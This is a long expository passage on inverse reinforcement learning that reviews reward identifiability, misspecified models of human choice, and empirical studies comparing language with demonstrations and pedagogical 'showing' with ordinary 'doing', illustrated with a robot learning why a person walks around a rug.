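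The designer's purpose in inferring a reward matters too. Skalse and Abate point out that the reward needs to match the demonstrator's real intentions if the designer wants to learn what the demonstrator values, but not if the designer only wants to imitate them better.

The candidate rewards can lead to different behavior when the robot plans with a different discount factor. Suppose it learned the shaped reward in the coat example but plans with γ = 0.85. It values fetching the coat at −9 + 0.85 × 16 = 4.6 and goes straight out. Under the original reward, fetching the coat would be worth 5.1, so the robot should have fetched it. A smaller mismatch in the discount factor can also reverse the choice if the potential is larger in magnitude. With Φ = −100 at the hooks, γ = 0.89 is enough.

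A change in the transition function can have an equally large effect. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where a robot that tries to move right goes right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 point for any move to the right, including diagonals, and takes away 1 for any move to the left. Another takes away 1 for a move straight right but gives 2 for each diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 point under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves in the direction it chooses, it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

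Their general result covers every behavioural model in which these changes leave behaviour the same, including all three in the table. If the new environment's transition function differs in even one situation, or its discount factor differs at all, no learner based on such a model is guaranteed to find the best policy there. For the discount factor, the result also requires that actions have some effect on what happens next. Each set of indistinguishable rewards also contains some that are nearly opposite in the new environment.

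This result only rules out a guarantee. A real learner might still avoid the reward that sends the robot the wrong way, for example by preferring simple rewards. But Skalse and Abate prove that no preference among the candidates can restore the guarantee on its own. When two people with different goals behave the same way, the learner gives the same answer for both. If the difference between their goals matters, that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

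A designer who knows something about the real reward can restore the guarantee by allowing the learner to consider only rewards of that kind. For example, if rewards depend only on the situation and the action, redistribution among outcomes can no longer happen by itself. If only one particular step can earn a reward, potential shaping is impossible. Such limits help only if the person's actual reward fits them, and the demonstrations may not show whether it does.

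### When the model of the person is wrong

In practice, the learner's behavioural model is always at least slightly wrong, although we have so far assumed it is right. The hidden route behind the sofa is an example of what Freedman, Shah and Dragan call choice set misspecification, a mistake about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues' finding that this mistake can be catastrophic, then work out which errors in a behavioural model are safe.

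A learner that assumes optimal choices can't tolerate any. One that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices does better, especially if it only has to find the best policy. The person may then depart from the softmax formula in any way she likes, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the learner has to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless mistake is a wrong value of β. A wrong β multiplies the whole inferred reward by a positive number, which doesn't affect the ranking. (It did affect the probabilities for the rug and the wall, because the robot there had a short list of goals with fixed penalties and had seen only a few choices.)

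For the maximal causal entropy model, too, a wrong weight on the bonus for variety is the only error that is sure to leave the ranking right. The model resembles the Boltzmann-rational model, but the two are not interchangeable. A person who values variety may most often take an action that isn't the best, so a learner that treats her most frequent action as the best one will misinterpret her behavior.

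None of the three models is robust to even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function. Here the transfer problem arises during inference, because the learner interprets choices that the person made under one discount factor as if she had made them under another. The learner can't guarantee an error below 0.5 in the inferred reward, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 is the greatest possible difference.

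This is a problem because the standard models misdescribe how people value delayed rewards. In these models, a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each step of delay. Skalse and Abate cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, which means that the first short delay reduces a reward's value by a larger proportion than the same delay added later.

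Their result on *perturbation robustness* concerns small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable when a learner estimates probabilities from a limited number of choices. For a behavioural model to be robust to these errors, very different rewards must produce clearly different policies under it. Skalse and Abate prove that this is never true of a continuous model, in which a slight change in the reward causes only a slight change in behaviour. If fetching the coat were better by only 0.004 points, a softmax chooser with β = 1 would fetch it 50.1% of the time, and one with the opposite preference would fetch it 49.9% of the time. A learner would need about 250,000 observed choices for that gap to reach two standard errors.

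The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it depends only on the direction of a preference, not its strength. A person who barely cares about her coat loses little if the robot guesses wrong. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't exclude such weak preferences, because potential shaping can make the rewards larger without making the preference stronger.

Experimental results are more moderate than the theorems. Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that wrong behavioural models led to large errors, but that the errors shrank as the models improved. This suggests realistic models of human bias are worth building, even if no proof establishes how realistic they need to be.

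### A rational person and her mirror image

If the designer doesn't know how people turn goals into actions, the learner can't infer both the goals and that process from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

We can model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The learner sees only the policy and has to infer both parts. But for any reward function and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. So without assumptions about the planner, even complete knowledge of what the person does cannot rule out any reward function.

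One of these explanations reverses both the person's goal and how well she pursues it. Suppose she goes round the rug because she wants to protect it and chooses well. Someone who wants the rug ruined, but always does the worst thing for her own goal, would take the same route. The softmax formula for routes gives the same result in both cases because it depends on β multiplied by the value of the route, and reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged.

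More demonstrations don't help, because the mirror-image explanation fits the behavior equally well in every room. The demonstration in the second room distinguished the goal about the rug from the goal about the wall, but it couldn't distinguish either goal from its opposite. A robot that picked the wrong explanation would try to drive over the rug.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they argue that this preference doesn't rescue the learner. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy from them with little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. Three useless explanations come close to that limit:

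- The person has no preferences, and her planner simply produces her behaviour.
- She gets a point for doing whatever she in fact does, and her planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She loses a point for doing whatever she in fact does, and her planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

They expect a sensible explanation to be longer because it has to describe her preferences and biases separately. Its mirror image needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity is little help in choosing between the two.

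The argument has an acknowledged gap. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The claim is therefore restricted to "reasonable" languages, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But someone would already have to know the right answer to design a language that favours it.

### Assumptions about people

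Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. They compare this to Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. For example, using the softmax model with a positive β rules out the mirror image, and few people would object to that. Inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful despite the theorem, but the goal it infers depends partly on the designer's assumptions, however much data there is.

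Ordinary lapses are harder to interpret. Suppose a woman means to leave a party at ten and is still there at midnight. She may have enjoyed herself and changed her mind, or she may have wanted to leave and kept putting it off. A friend could probably tell which, partly from knowing what people are like. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and they take this as a sign that people share assumptions about each other. It might be possible to give a machine some of these assumptions.

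Evans and colleagues wrote particular biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, into the behavioural model and then inferred the bias and the preferences together. This works only for biases the designer has thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried instead to learn the biases from data, in a separate step from learning the reward. According to Skalse and Abate, this approach ran into significant practical difficulties.

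### Watching people in several environments

Demonstrations in different environments can remove much of the ambiguity if we know how the person chooses actions to pursue a goal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. They assume the person balances reward against variety in their actions, as in the maximal causal entropy model.

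In the coat example, let a be the reward for going to the hooks, b the reward for going from the hooks to the door, and c the reward for going straight out. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the person fetches her coat 60% of the time, so a + 0.9b − c = 0.4. If she becomes less patient, with γ = 0.8, and fetches it only 45% of the time, then a + 0.8b − c = −0.2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.1b = 0.6, so b is 6. Under the shaped reward, where b was 16, she would have fetched it 23% of the time, so her behaviour now rules that reward out.

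People don't become more or less patient on request. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers several experts who share a reward but differ in their discount factors or surroundings. The difficulty is then finding people who want the same thing.

Changing the surroundings is often more practical, as when someone moves the rug against the wall. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for a learner that can watch the person in any environment it chooses. The number of environments it needs grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the permitted error, so each thousandfold increase in situations adds the same small number of environments. They also describe a version for learners with a limited choice of environments,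 which chooses each new environment to rule out as many candidate rewards as it can.

These results are consistent with the transfer theorems, which concern a learner that has watched the person in only one environment. Cao and colleagues also assume that the reward depends only on the situation and the action. Skalse and Abate let it depend on the outcome too, so the learner has more to determine.

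A robot may not need the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments (ones whose transition matrices are linearly independent) can guarantee successful transfer even when they don't fully identify the reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly settles for a reward that leads a player to respond to the others in nearly the same way. Yet watching a single fixed pair of strategies can be too little even for that, because the other player is in effect part of the environment and the learner has seen only one version of it.

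### Asking as well as watching

Skalse and Abate also suggest combining demonstrations with other evidence. Suppose the person could say which she prefers between any two gambles over whole routes, such as a certain detour versus a 50% chance of a clear path and a 50% chance of crossing the rug. Their mathematics shows that her answers would determine the reward up to potential shaping and a positive multiple. This would remove the ambiguity about chance outcomes that caused the trouble on the slippery floor. The remaining ambiguity is harmless under any transition function, though a change of discount factor could still cause errors.

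No one could answer all those questions, but a few well-chosen ones might settle what many more walks to the door would not. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, though, because answering is also behaviour, and the woman who always acts against her own goal would give the wrong answer. A robot that believes a person who says she wants the rug kept clean is already assuming that people usually say what they mean.

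## What do demonstrations lose that words carry, and what do words lose?

A person who can tell a robot to keep off the rug may not need to demonstrate walking around it. But a demonstration would also show how fast to go, how much room to leave and which side to pass on, all of which the instruction leaves out. Researchers have compared words and demonstrations by restricting teachers to one or the other, and by counting what people mention after watching a task.

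### Rules with several conditions

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired 416 people as teachers and learners in an online game. The learner steered a figure around a screen with 20 objects on it, five in each corner, and had eight seconds to collect the good ones. A good object earned a point and a bad one lost a point, but only the teacher could see which were which. After each round, some teachers sent the learner chat messages, while others replayed that level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to give the value of each of the eight possible kinds of object.

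The objects differed in colour (blue or pink), shape (square or triangle) and fill (solid or hollow), and a rule about these features determined their value. The researchers ranked the rules by Boolean complexity, roughly the number of times a formula for the rule has to mention a feature. "Pink is good" has a complexity of 1. The rule described in one chat message as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes" has a complexity of 4. The hardest rule had a complexity of 6 and depended on all three features.

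Both groups did worse as the rules became more complex, but learners who received messages gave more correct answers than those who only watched demonstrations, and their lead grew with complexity. The published regression coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rule, 2.3 times for the middle one and 3.6 times for the hardest.

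People who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. For example, someone who sees a teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good and nothing else is. After allowing for the true rule, Sumers and colleagues found that the rules implied by learners' answers were about half a point less complex after demonstrations than after chat. The evidence for this effect is weak (p = 0.045), and part of it may be due to teachers who deliberately taught an easier rule that would earn enough points.

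An earlier version of the game shows more precisely what learners miss when they only watch. In *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), objects had values from −10 to 10. Circles had positive values, triangles were worth zero, and squares had negative values, while colour determined the size of the gain or loss. For half the players, pink circles were the best objects. The researchers used each learner's last three rounds to estimate how much weight the learner gave to each feature. Learners who had watched replays gave more weight to circles in general than learners who had received messages. But only learners whose teachers had described the colours and shapes in chat valued pink circles correctly.

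A replay makes it hard to learn how much each object is worth. If the teacher collects three circles and scores 18 points, the learner can't tell that two were worth 8 each and the third only 2. In chat, many teachers named the best objects straight away, and one repeated "yellow circles" several times in a row, but they mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

Human teachers come to such games with words for colours and shapes, which might account for the whole advantage of language. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) therefore used pairs of neural networks that started with no common language. The teacher network is given the number of points each colour and shape is worth. The student network has to pick the best of three objects that the teacher isn't shown. The teacher sends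 up to ten initially meaningless symbols in one version and two sample choices in the other. Teacher and student train together for 128,000 games, so they develop their own conventions.

Students did better with demonstrations when there were three colours and three shapes, but better with language when there were four, five or six of each. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because each demonstration covers only one set of three objects, while a message meaning "red is good" applies to every set with something red in it. Going from three colours and shapes to six raises the number of possible sets from 84 to 7,140, but the number of colours and shapes to be ranked only from 6 to 12.

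Language did better even though five demonstrations allow over a hundred times as many combinations as five symbols do, so its advantage does not come from having more possible signals. The result for the simplest task is less certain. That task has only 36 possible assignments of points, and the language pairs did well on the assignments they had trained on but worse on new ones, which suggests they had partly memorised the training assignments.

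### When teacher and learner see different things

In their second experiment, with 568 people, Sumers and colleagues hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers, who could still see where the good and bad objects were. Those using chat resorted to messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which gave a learner the value of two objects but not what they had in common. One teacher described every object in every round. Chat teachers who couldn't see the features sent more text than those who could, but their learners knew less at the end. Even with the simplest rule, these learners scored fewer points over the whole game than learners who had watched replays.

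Three-quarters of the demonstrations (1,078 of 1,430) earned the highest possible score for their level, and hiding the features made no significant difference. A teacher who can see the points can play well without knowing what the objects look like to the learner.

The 2020 game produced the same pattern, with these average scores:

| Teaching method | Teacher also sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only point values |
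|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chat from a teacher who couldn't see the features didn't help on average. Players who could see the point values averaged 168, so even the best teaching produced less than half of the possible improvement over playing without a teacher. When teacher and learner saw the same things, language and demonstration led to similar overall scores in this game (100 and 98), because the more precise messages were also less complete.

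In both games, though, only the teacher lacked the relevant features. The learner could always see them, so it could make sense of a replay. If a robot's camera can't distinguish a beige rug from a beige floor, the robot can't follow the instruction "keep off the rug". A demonstration of walking round the rug won't help either, because the robot can't detect what the detour avoids.

Demonstrations also depend more on the teacher's skill. Yu and colleagues trained some teacher networks on only 5% of the possible assignments of points. Students who relied on these teachers' demonstrations did no better than chance, while students who received their messages did much better than chance. In the run the researchers analysed, the teacher used only two messages, which can't have conveyed much more than which colours and shapes tended to be good. A rough generalisation was evidently more useful than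 two exact choices by a teacher who often didn't know what to choose.

Demonstrations leave more of the work to the learner than words do. In the 2023 experiment, when the rule had a complexity of 4, people who taught by demonstration found the game easy, while their learners found it hard. With chat and a shared view, both found it easy. A demonstrator only has to do the task well, but the learner then has to work out why those actions were right. Someone who writes instructions has to think about what the learner already knows and can see.

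Sumers and colleagues let only the teacher send chat messages, which probably made language look more fragile than it is in ordinary conversation. A learner who could reply might have told the teacher about the colours, and they could then have agreed on words for them. The researchers also tested only rules about combinations of features. They note that teachers of music, dance, cooking and sport rely on demonstration even though these fields have large specialised vocabularies.

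### What people leave out of instructions

Outside such games, people decide for themselves how much to say. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 students videos of a simulated robot carrying out 15 household tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl or sorting food by colour. The students had to work out what the robot's user wanted without a description of the task, then write what they would naturally say to get another person to do the same thing. The researchers chose a human listener because people may speak more literally to a robot.

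They then broke each task down into single manipulations, each with an action, an object and a destination, and compared these with the 750 instructions:

| Manipulations in the task | Average words | Parts mentioned at all | Parts clear without seeing the scene | Manipulations described separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.1 | 95% | 89% | 100% |
| Two | 12.7 | 86% | 58% | 66% |
| Three or more | 15.8 | 74% | 27% | 21% |

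"Parts" here means the actions, objects and destinations. For the longest tasks, people used about five words or fewer per manipulation, compared with nine for the shortest. They described several manipulations with a single phrase and relied on the listener to look around.

How they did this depended on the task. When no common rule covered the manipulations, 63% of instructions listed them one by one. When a rule such as "all the black objects go in the bin" covered them, only 12% did, and 57% described the objects as a group. For tasks with an obvious purpose, such as clearing a table, 55% gave the purpose and left the listener to work out the rest.

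Some of the omissions in these instructions are not losses. "Put all the black objects in the bin" doesn't specify how many there are, so it also works in another room with different objects. A list, like a demonstration, would cover only the objects in the original room. The students, who had only the videos to go by, may also have left out details they judged incidental, such as exactly where the robot put the mug. Still, about a quarter of the parts of the longest tasks went unmentioned even indirectly, and a listener would have had to supply them from common sense.

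Today's robots are not good at working out what an instruction leaves unstated. Xu and Wu gave the robot model π0.5 the same 120 simulated tasks with different instructions. It succeeded in 38.0% of attempts when the instruction named every action, object and destination. The success rate fell by 2.8 percentage points when the robot had to look at the scene to see which object was meant, and by 4.5 points when the instruction described the desired result instead of the action. It fell by 11.1 points when the instruction left out the objects and destinations, and by 15.2 points when it gave only a purpose.

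On tasks with several manipulations, the robot model succeeded in 23.5% of attempts when given the full instructions. Grouping objects under a shared verb ("put the mug and bowl in the left bin") lowered the success rate by 7.6 percentage points, and describing them as a set ("all the yellow objects") lowered it by 10.4. Two other robot models showed the same general pattern at lower success rates.

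These figures reflect the limits of these particular robots as well as the limits of words. The models learned from short commands, usually about a single action, and a person would easily have understood "I need room on this table". Even when the instructions left nothing out, the best of the three models failed at most tasks, so better wording alone would not have made it reliable. But the figures do show that people compress their instructions most when there is most to do, which is when these robots need the most detail.

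### Movements, distances and speed

People can struggle to describe a movement in words even when they know exactly what it looks like. In *Just Like This*, a 2027 conference paper, El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto tested this with software for building animated 3D scenes. Twelve people watched animations of a door opening, a flock of birds flying and a flag moving in the wind. They were given no verbal description and had to get the software to reproduce each animation.

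Each participant did three tasks with speech alone, three with speech and pointing, and three with a full system that also let them show sizes with two hands and demonstrate movements. A sensor on the desk tracked their hands. If someone said "open it like this" about a door and traced an arc, the software fitted a circle to the hand's path. The circle's plane gave the hinge's direction and its centre gave the hinge's position, while the arc showed how far and how fast the door should open.

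The software also had to distinguish a door that opens once from one that swings back, so it compared the hand's net turn with its total turn. If the hand turns 80 degrees and stops, both are 80 degrees. If it then turns back to its starting point, the net turn is about zero and the total is 160 degrees.

The movement alone was ambiguous, however, because the same arc could show how a door opens or where a bird flies. A language model therefore interpreted it together with the words, the scene and whatever the person was pointing at. One participant asked for a door "hinged to the top and that opens like this", describing the hinge in words and showing the swing by hand. Another said only that she needed a door "right here". The software prompted her to show how it should open, and she did so with a movement.

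Participants reported finishing 17 of 36 trials with speech alone (47%), 25 with speech and pointing (69%), and 32 with the full system (89%). The difference was biggest in the door task, which three of the twelve finished with speech alone and all twelve finished with the full system. Nine chose the full system when asked which version they would keep. One said it was easier to convey "measurements, heights and distances" by pointing and showing, and another said the same of "specific fine motions".

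This supports the idea that showing helps with movement, but less strongly than 89% against 47% suggests. Participants counted as "finished" when they were satisfied, whether or not the result matched the animation. El Alaoui and colleagues also used 14 measures of how well the results matched, and none differed reliably between the three versions after correction for the number of tests. For example, the error in the birds' wingbeat speed averaged 2.6 beats per second with the full system and at least 6.0 with the others, but with so few participants, the difference could be due to chance.

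The study also cannot isolate the contribution of demonstrated movement, because the full system added movement and two-handed sizes at the same time. The full system's advantage over speech with pointing was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). People pointed in 81% of their turns with the full system but demonstrated a movement in only 21%, so much of the benefit may have come from being able to point to a place. Using their hands also tired people slightly. They rated the physical demand at 23.3 out of 100, compared with 2.9 for speech alone.

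### Prohibitions, reasons and priorities

None of these experiments directly tested how well each channel conveys a prohibition, but there is good reason to think demonstrations do it badly. Sumers and colleagues give castling in chess as an example of a complicated rule. The king moves two squares towards a rook and the rook jumps to the king's other side, but only if the king is not in check, neither piece has moved before, no piece stands between them, and the king doesn't cross a square where it would be in check. A player who castles correctly meets all these conditions at once, so the move doesn't reveal any of them. A learner would have to see the player decline to castle in positions where just one condition fails, and even then the player might have declined because some other move was better.

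Similarly, in the second round of the 2023 game, most people who taught by demonstration collected five good objects in one corner and then headed for the next-best corner. The first corner had nothing to avoid, so this part of the replay showed only what to collect.

A demonstration can suggest a prohibition if the person makes an extra effort to comply with it, such as the two extra steps round the rug. It can also include prohibitions that hardly anyone would think to put in an instruction. The woman who walks to the door doesn't want to knock over the lamp or tread on the cat, and her path avoids both. A robot that stays close to that path will avoid them too without having learned either prohibition, as long as the cat doesn't move. A demonstration may therefore be better than an instruction for prohibitions that a person takes for granted, though an instruction is better for those she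 has in mind.

Words have a clearer advantage in conveying reasons. If she avoids the rug only because the varnish under it is wet, the robot should stop making the detour tomorrow. It can't learn that from watching her walk, but one sentence would be enough if the robot knows that varnish dries. People do state purposes, as the students did in their instructions for clearing a table, but those instructions often gave the purpose instead of the details, and π0.5 did worst with them.

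Both demonstrations and words can lose priorities. A choice reveals a priority only when the person has to give up one aim for another. The detour shows that keeping off the rug is worth at least two steps to her, but not whether it is worth twenty, or whether she would run straight across in a fire. The learners who undervalued pink circles in the 2020 game had a related problem, because they could see what the teacher collected but not how much each object mattered. A speaker can rank her aims outright, but in practice she may name only the first, as many of the chat teachers did.

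### The two channels side by side

The table puts this evidence together. "Argument only" marks entries for which none of the five studies provides a direct test.

| What has to be conveyed | Demonstration | Instruction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | The learner has to infer it, which gets harder as conditions are added | States it directly, if both sides have words for the relevant features | Sumers and colleagues, 2023; Yu and colleagues |
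| Scope and exceptions | Conveys the broad pattern but often not the finer distinctions | Can be exact, but speakers leave cases out | Sumers and colleagues, 2020 |
| Prohibitions | Shows them only if the person visibly refuses something or accepts a cost; may include unspoken ones (argument only) | Can state any that the speaker thinks of (argument only) | No direct test |
| Reasons | The same actions fit many reasons (argument only) | Can give them, sometimes at the expense of detail | Xu and Wu, for instructions |
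| Priorities | Shows what was chosen but not how much each part mattered; reveals conflicts only if they arise (second point: argument only) | Can rank aims, but speakers may name only the first | Sumers and colleagues, 2020, for the value of objects |
| Manner | Shows the movement itself | Needs a description, which can be hard to find | El Alaoui and colleagues, for reported completion but not accuracy |
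| Timing | Includes a pace, whether or not it matters (argument only) | Suits corrections such as "slower" (argument only) | El Alaoui and colleagues found no reliable difference |
| Spatial detail | Gives exact places and sizes, including irrelevant ones | Often depends on the listener seeing the scene | Xu and Wu; comments from participants in El Alaoui and colleagues' study |

Sumers and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a teacher could combine demonstrations and words, first demonstrating the general behaviour and then correcting particular points in words. They didn't test this, since each of their teachers could use only one or the other. El Alaoui and colleagues combined the two, but they compared the combination only with versions that lacked demonstrated movement, never with demonstration alone.

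The walk to the door shows why the order makes sense. Her route in the first room left only the rug and the wall as likely reasons for the detour. Four words, "the wall doesn't matter", would then tell the robot which one it was, if the robot knows what a wall is.

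## Do examples work better when the demonstrator is trying to teach?

So far, the woman has walked to the door as she would on any other day. If she knew the robot was learning from her, she might stray from the wall on purpose to make it clear that only the rug matters. *Showing Versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) calls ordinary performance "doing" and performance meant to teach "showing". Its example of showing is a cook who makes a point of washing her hands after touching raw chicken, so that a beginner notices that the chicken mustn't touch other food. In simple tests, algorithms learn more from showing than from doing. But a robot can make serious mistakes if it assumes that someone is showing when she is only doing.

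### How a teacher chooses a route

A good teaching example fits the rule being taught and fits other rules badly. Suppose the rule is "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both fit it, but a learner who sees {2, 2, 2} will probably think the rule is "the number 2".

Ho and colleagues turn this idea into a formula by adding a step to inverse reinforcement learning. As before, someone who is doing the task chooses routes by the softmax model, and an observer infers her goal from her route. The teacher anticipates the observer's conclusion and favours routes that would lead the observer to the true goal:

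P(route | goal, showing) = belief(route)^α / Σ belief(each possible route)^α

Here belief(route) is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal after seeing that route. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative routes, just as β in the softmax model sets how strongly the demonstrator favours valuable ones.

Suppose a third room offers two detours round the rug, each of six steps. One keeps to the wall and the other crosses the open floor. The short route has four steps, crosses the rug and leaves the wall. The robot considers the same three goals as before and starts by giving them equal probability. The woman's actual goal is to reach the door and avoid the rug. With β = 1 and α = 2, the formulas give these results:

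| Route | Chance that she takes it when doing | Robot's belief in her true goal afterwards | Chance that she takes it when showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across the rug | 2% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Detour along the wall | 49% | 32% | 13% |
| Detour across the open floor | 49% | 81% | 87% |

If the demonstrator is only doing the task, she has no reason to prefer either detour, but if she is trying to teach the robot, she usually crosses the open floor, because the other detour would lead the robot to infer that the wall probably mattered.

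The formula includes no direct penalty for the demonstrator's effort. Ho and colleagues therefore predicted that when extra steps carry little penalty, people who are trying to teach will even walk in loops to repeat a move that strongly indicates the goal.

### What people do when they are showing

In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the "showing" group earned one based on how well a partner did after watching their moves. For two of the goals, the model predicted that the showing group would enter from the side that best distinguished that goal from the others. They did so in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but the showing group swerved more on the way. They may have been trying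 to signal that they were heading straight for it.

The second experiment, with 58 people, used a board with white, orange, purple and cyan tiles. White tiles were always safe, while each of the other colours was either safe or deducted two points, which gives eight possible sets of rules. The people who were showing knew that someone else would watch their route and then cross a different board, and that the watcher's points would be added to their own bonus.

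On average, these people revisited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task. They often looped at the border between two safe colours. They also stepped on more colours and stayed on safe coloured tiles when white ones were available. An observer can learn that purple is safe from a trip back and forth over the purple tiles, even though the trip looks pointless.

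Ho and colleagues then gave both groups' routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not account for the possibility that a demonstrator was teaching. The algorithm inferred the true rewards more accurately from the showing group's routes than from the doing group's. They present the gain as a graph of the distance between inferred and true rewards, rather than as a single number.

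Showing had unusually little downside in this experiment. Steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points. A person who has to carry a tray round a rug may be less willing to make extra loops.

### One reward that only the person knows

Whether a demonstration is worth extra effort depends on what the robot will do with it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. If she wants coffee in the morning, the robot should learn to bring her coffee, not to want some itself. The shared reward gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, though teaching and learning aren't written into the rules.

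In their example, the person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1 that only the person knows, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At first, the robot treats all values of θ as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to act this way concludes that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

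Her best choice is to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), but the expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. So expert performance may not be the best way to teach the robot, even if the robot assumes expert performance, as it does in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert performance.

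They also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In one case, the expert's route went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there, while a route designed for teaching visited both valuable areas. Across the whole test, the robot lost less reward after learning from the teaching routes.

The teaching routes worked best when the robot expected the person to be good but not perfect, because a robot that expects perfection can rule out fewer goals.

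The simulated teacher could calculate how the robot would interpret each route, which a person can't easily do. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that people may find it easier to simply do the task well, because the best teaching also requires them to think about how the robot learns.

### The smallest set of demonstrations that suffices

A teacher who does know how the robot learns can also identify unnecessary demonstrations. Let r be the penalty for crossing the rug and w the penalty for leaving the wall, where neither is negative and each step has a penalty of 1. The woman's long route is at least as good as the short one only if r + w ≥ 2 in the first room, and only if r − w ≥ 2 in the second, where the rug lay along the wall. Any penalties that meet the second condition also meet the first. So if she makes no mistakes, the walk in the first room adds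 nothing to what the robot learns from the walk in the second.

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of reasoning to look for the smallest sufficient set of demonstrations. Their algorithm lists all the conditions that a reward must meet for the expert's behaviour to be optimal, and removes the redundant ones. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that establishes the most remaining conditions, until none are left. It aims to give the learner a reward that leads to the right behaviour, even if that isn't the expert's exact reward.

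On 20 random grids of 81 squares, the algorithm chose an average of 17 demonstrations, each a single action in a single situation, and took about a second. The learner then chose a wrong action in 0.7% of situations. An earlier method, designed to shrink the range of possible rewards as quickly as possible, took almost three hours. It stopped after about eight demonstrations, and the learner then chose a wrong action in 19% of situations.

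These results require a teacher who already knows the reward, never makes a mistake and knows what kind of learner she has. Brown and Niekum prove their guarantee for three families of inverse reinforcement learning algorithms. Even with a suitable learner, a sufficient set of demonstrations may leave some doubt. The robot in the earlier example allows for mistakes, so the second room alone would raise its belief in the right goal only to 0.89, while both rooms together raise it to 0.98.

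A robot that learns by behavioural cloning doesn't reason about penalties, so its teacher has to choose examples on a different principle. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that finding the smallest set of examples that will teach even a simple cloner is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently in every case. An approximate method can still find a reasonably small set.

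### A learner that assumes its demonstrator is teaching

The learner can also make assumptions about the teacher. In the third room, after the woman crosses the open floor, a robot that assumes she is only doing the task gives her true goal a probability of 81%. The probability rises to 96% if the robot assumes she is showing, in the way the formula describes, because she would be unlikely to choose that route to teach any other goal.

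Brown and Niekum built a learner that assumes the demonstrator is trying to teach. It favors rewards under which the demonstrations look both optimal and well chosen for teaching. A setting controls how much the second criterion counts, and at zero the method is an ordinary learner. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it needed fewer demonstrations than an ordinary learner. However, the demonstrations came from Brown and Niekum's own teaching algorithm, so the assumption was correct by design.

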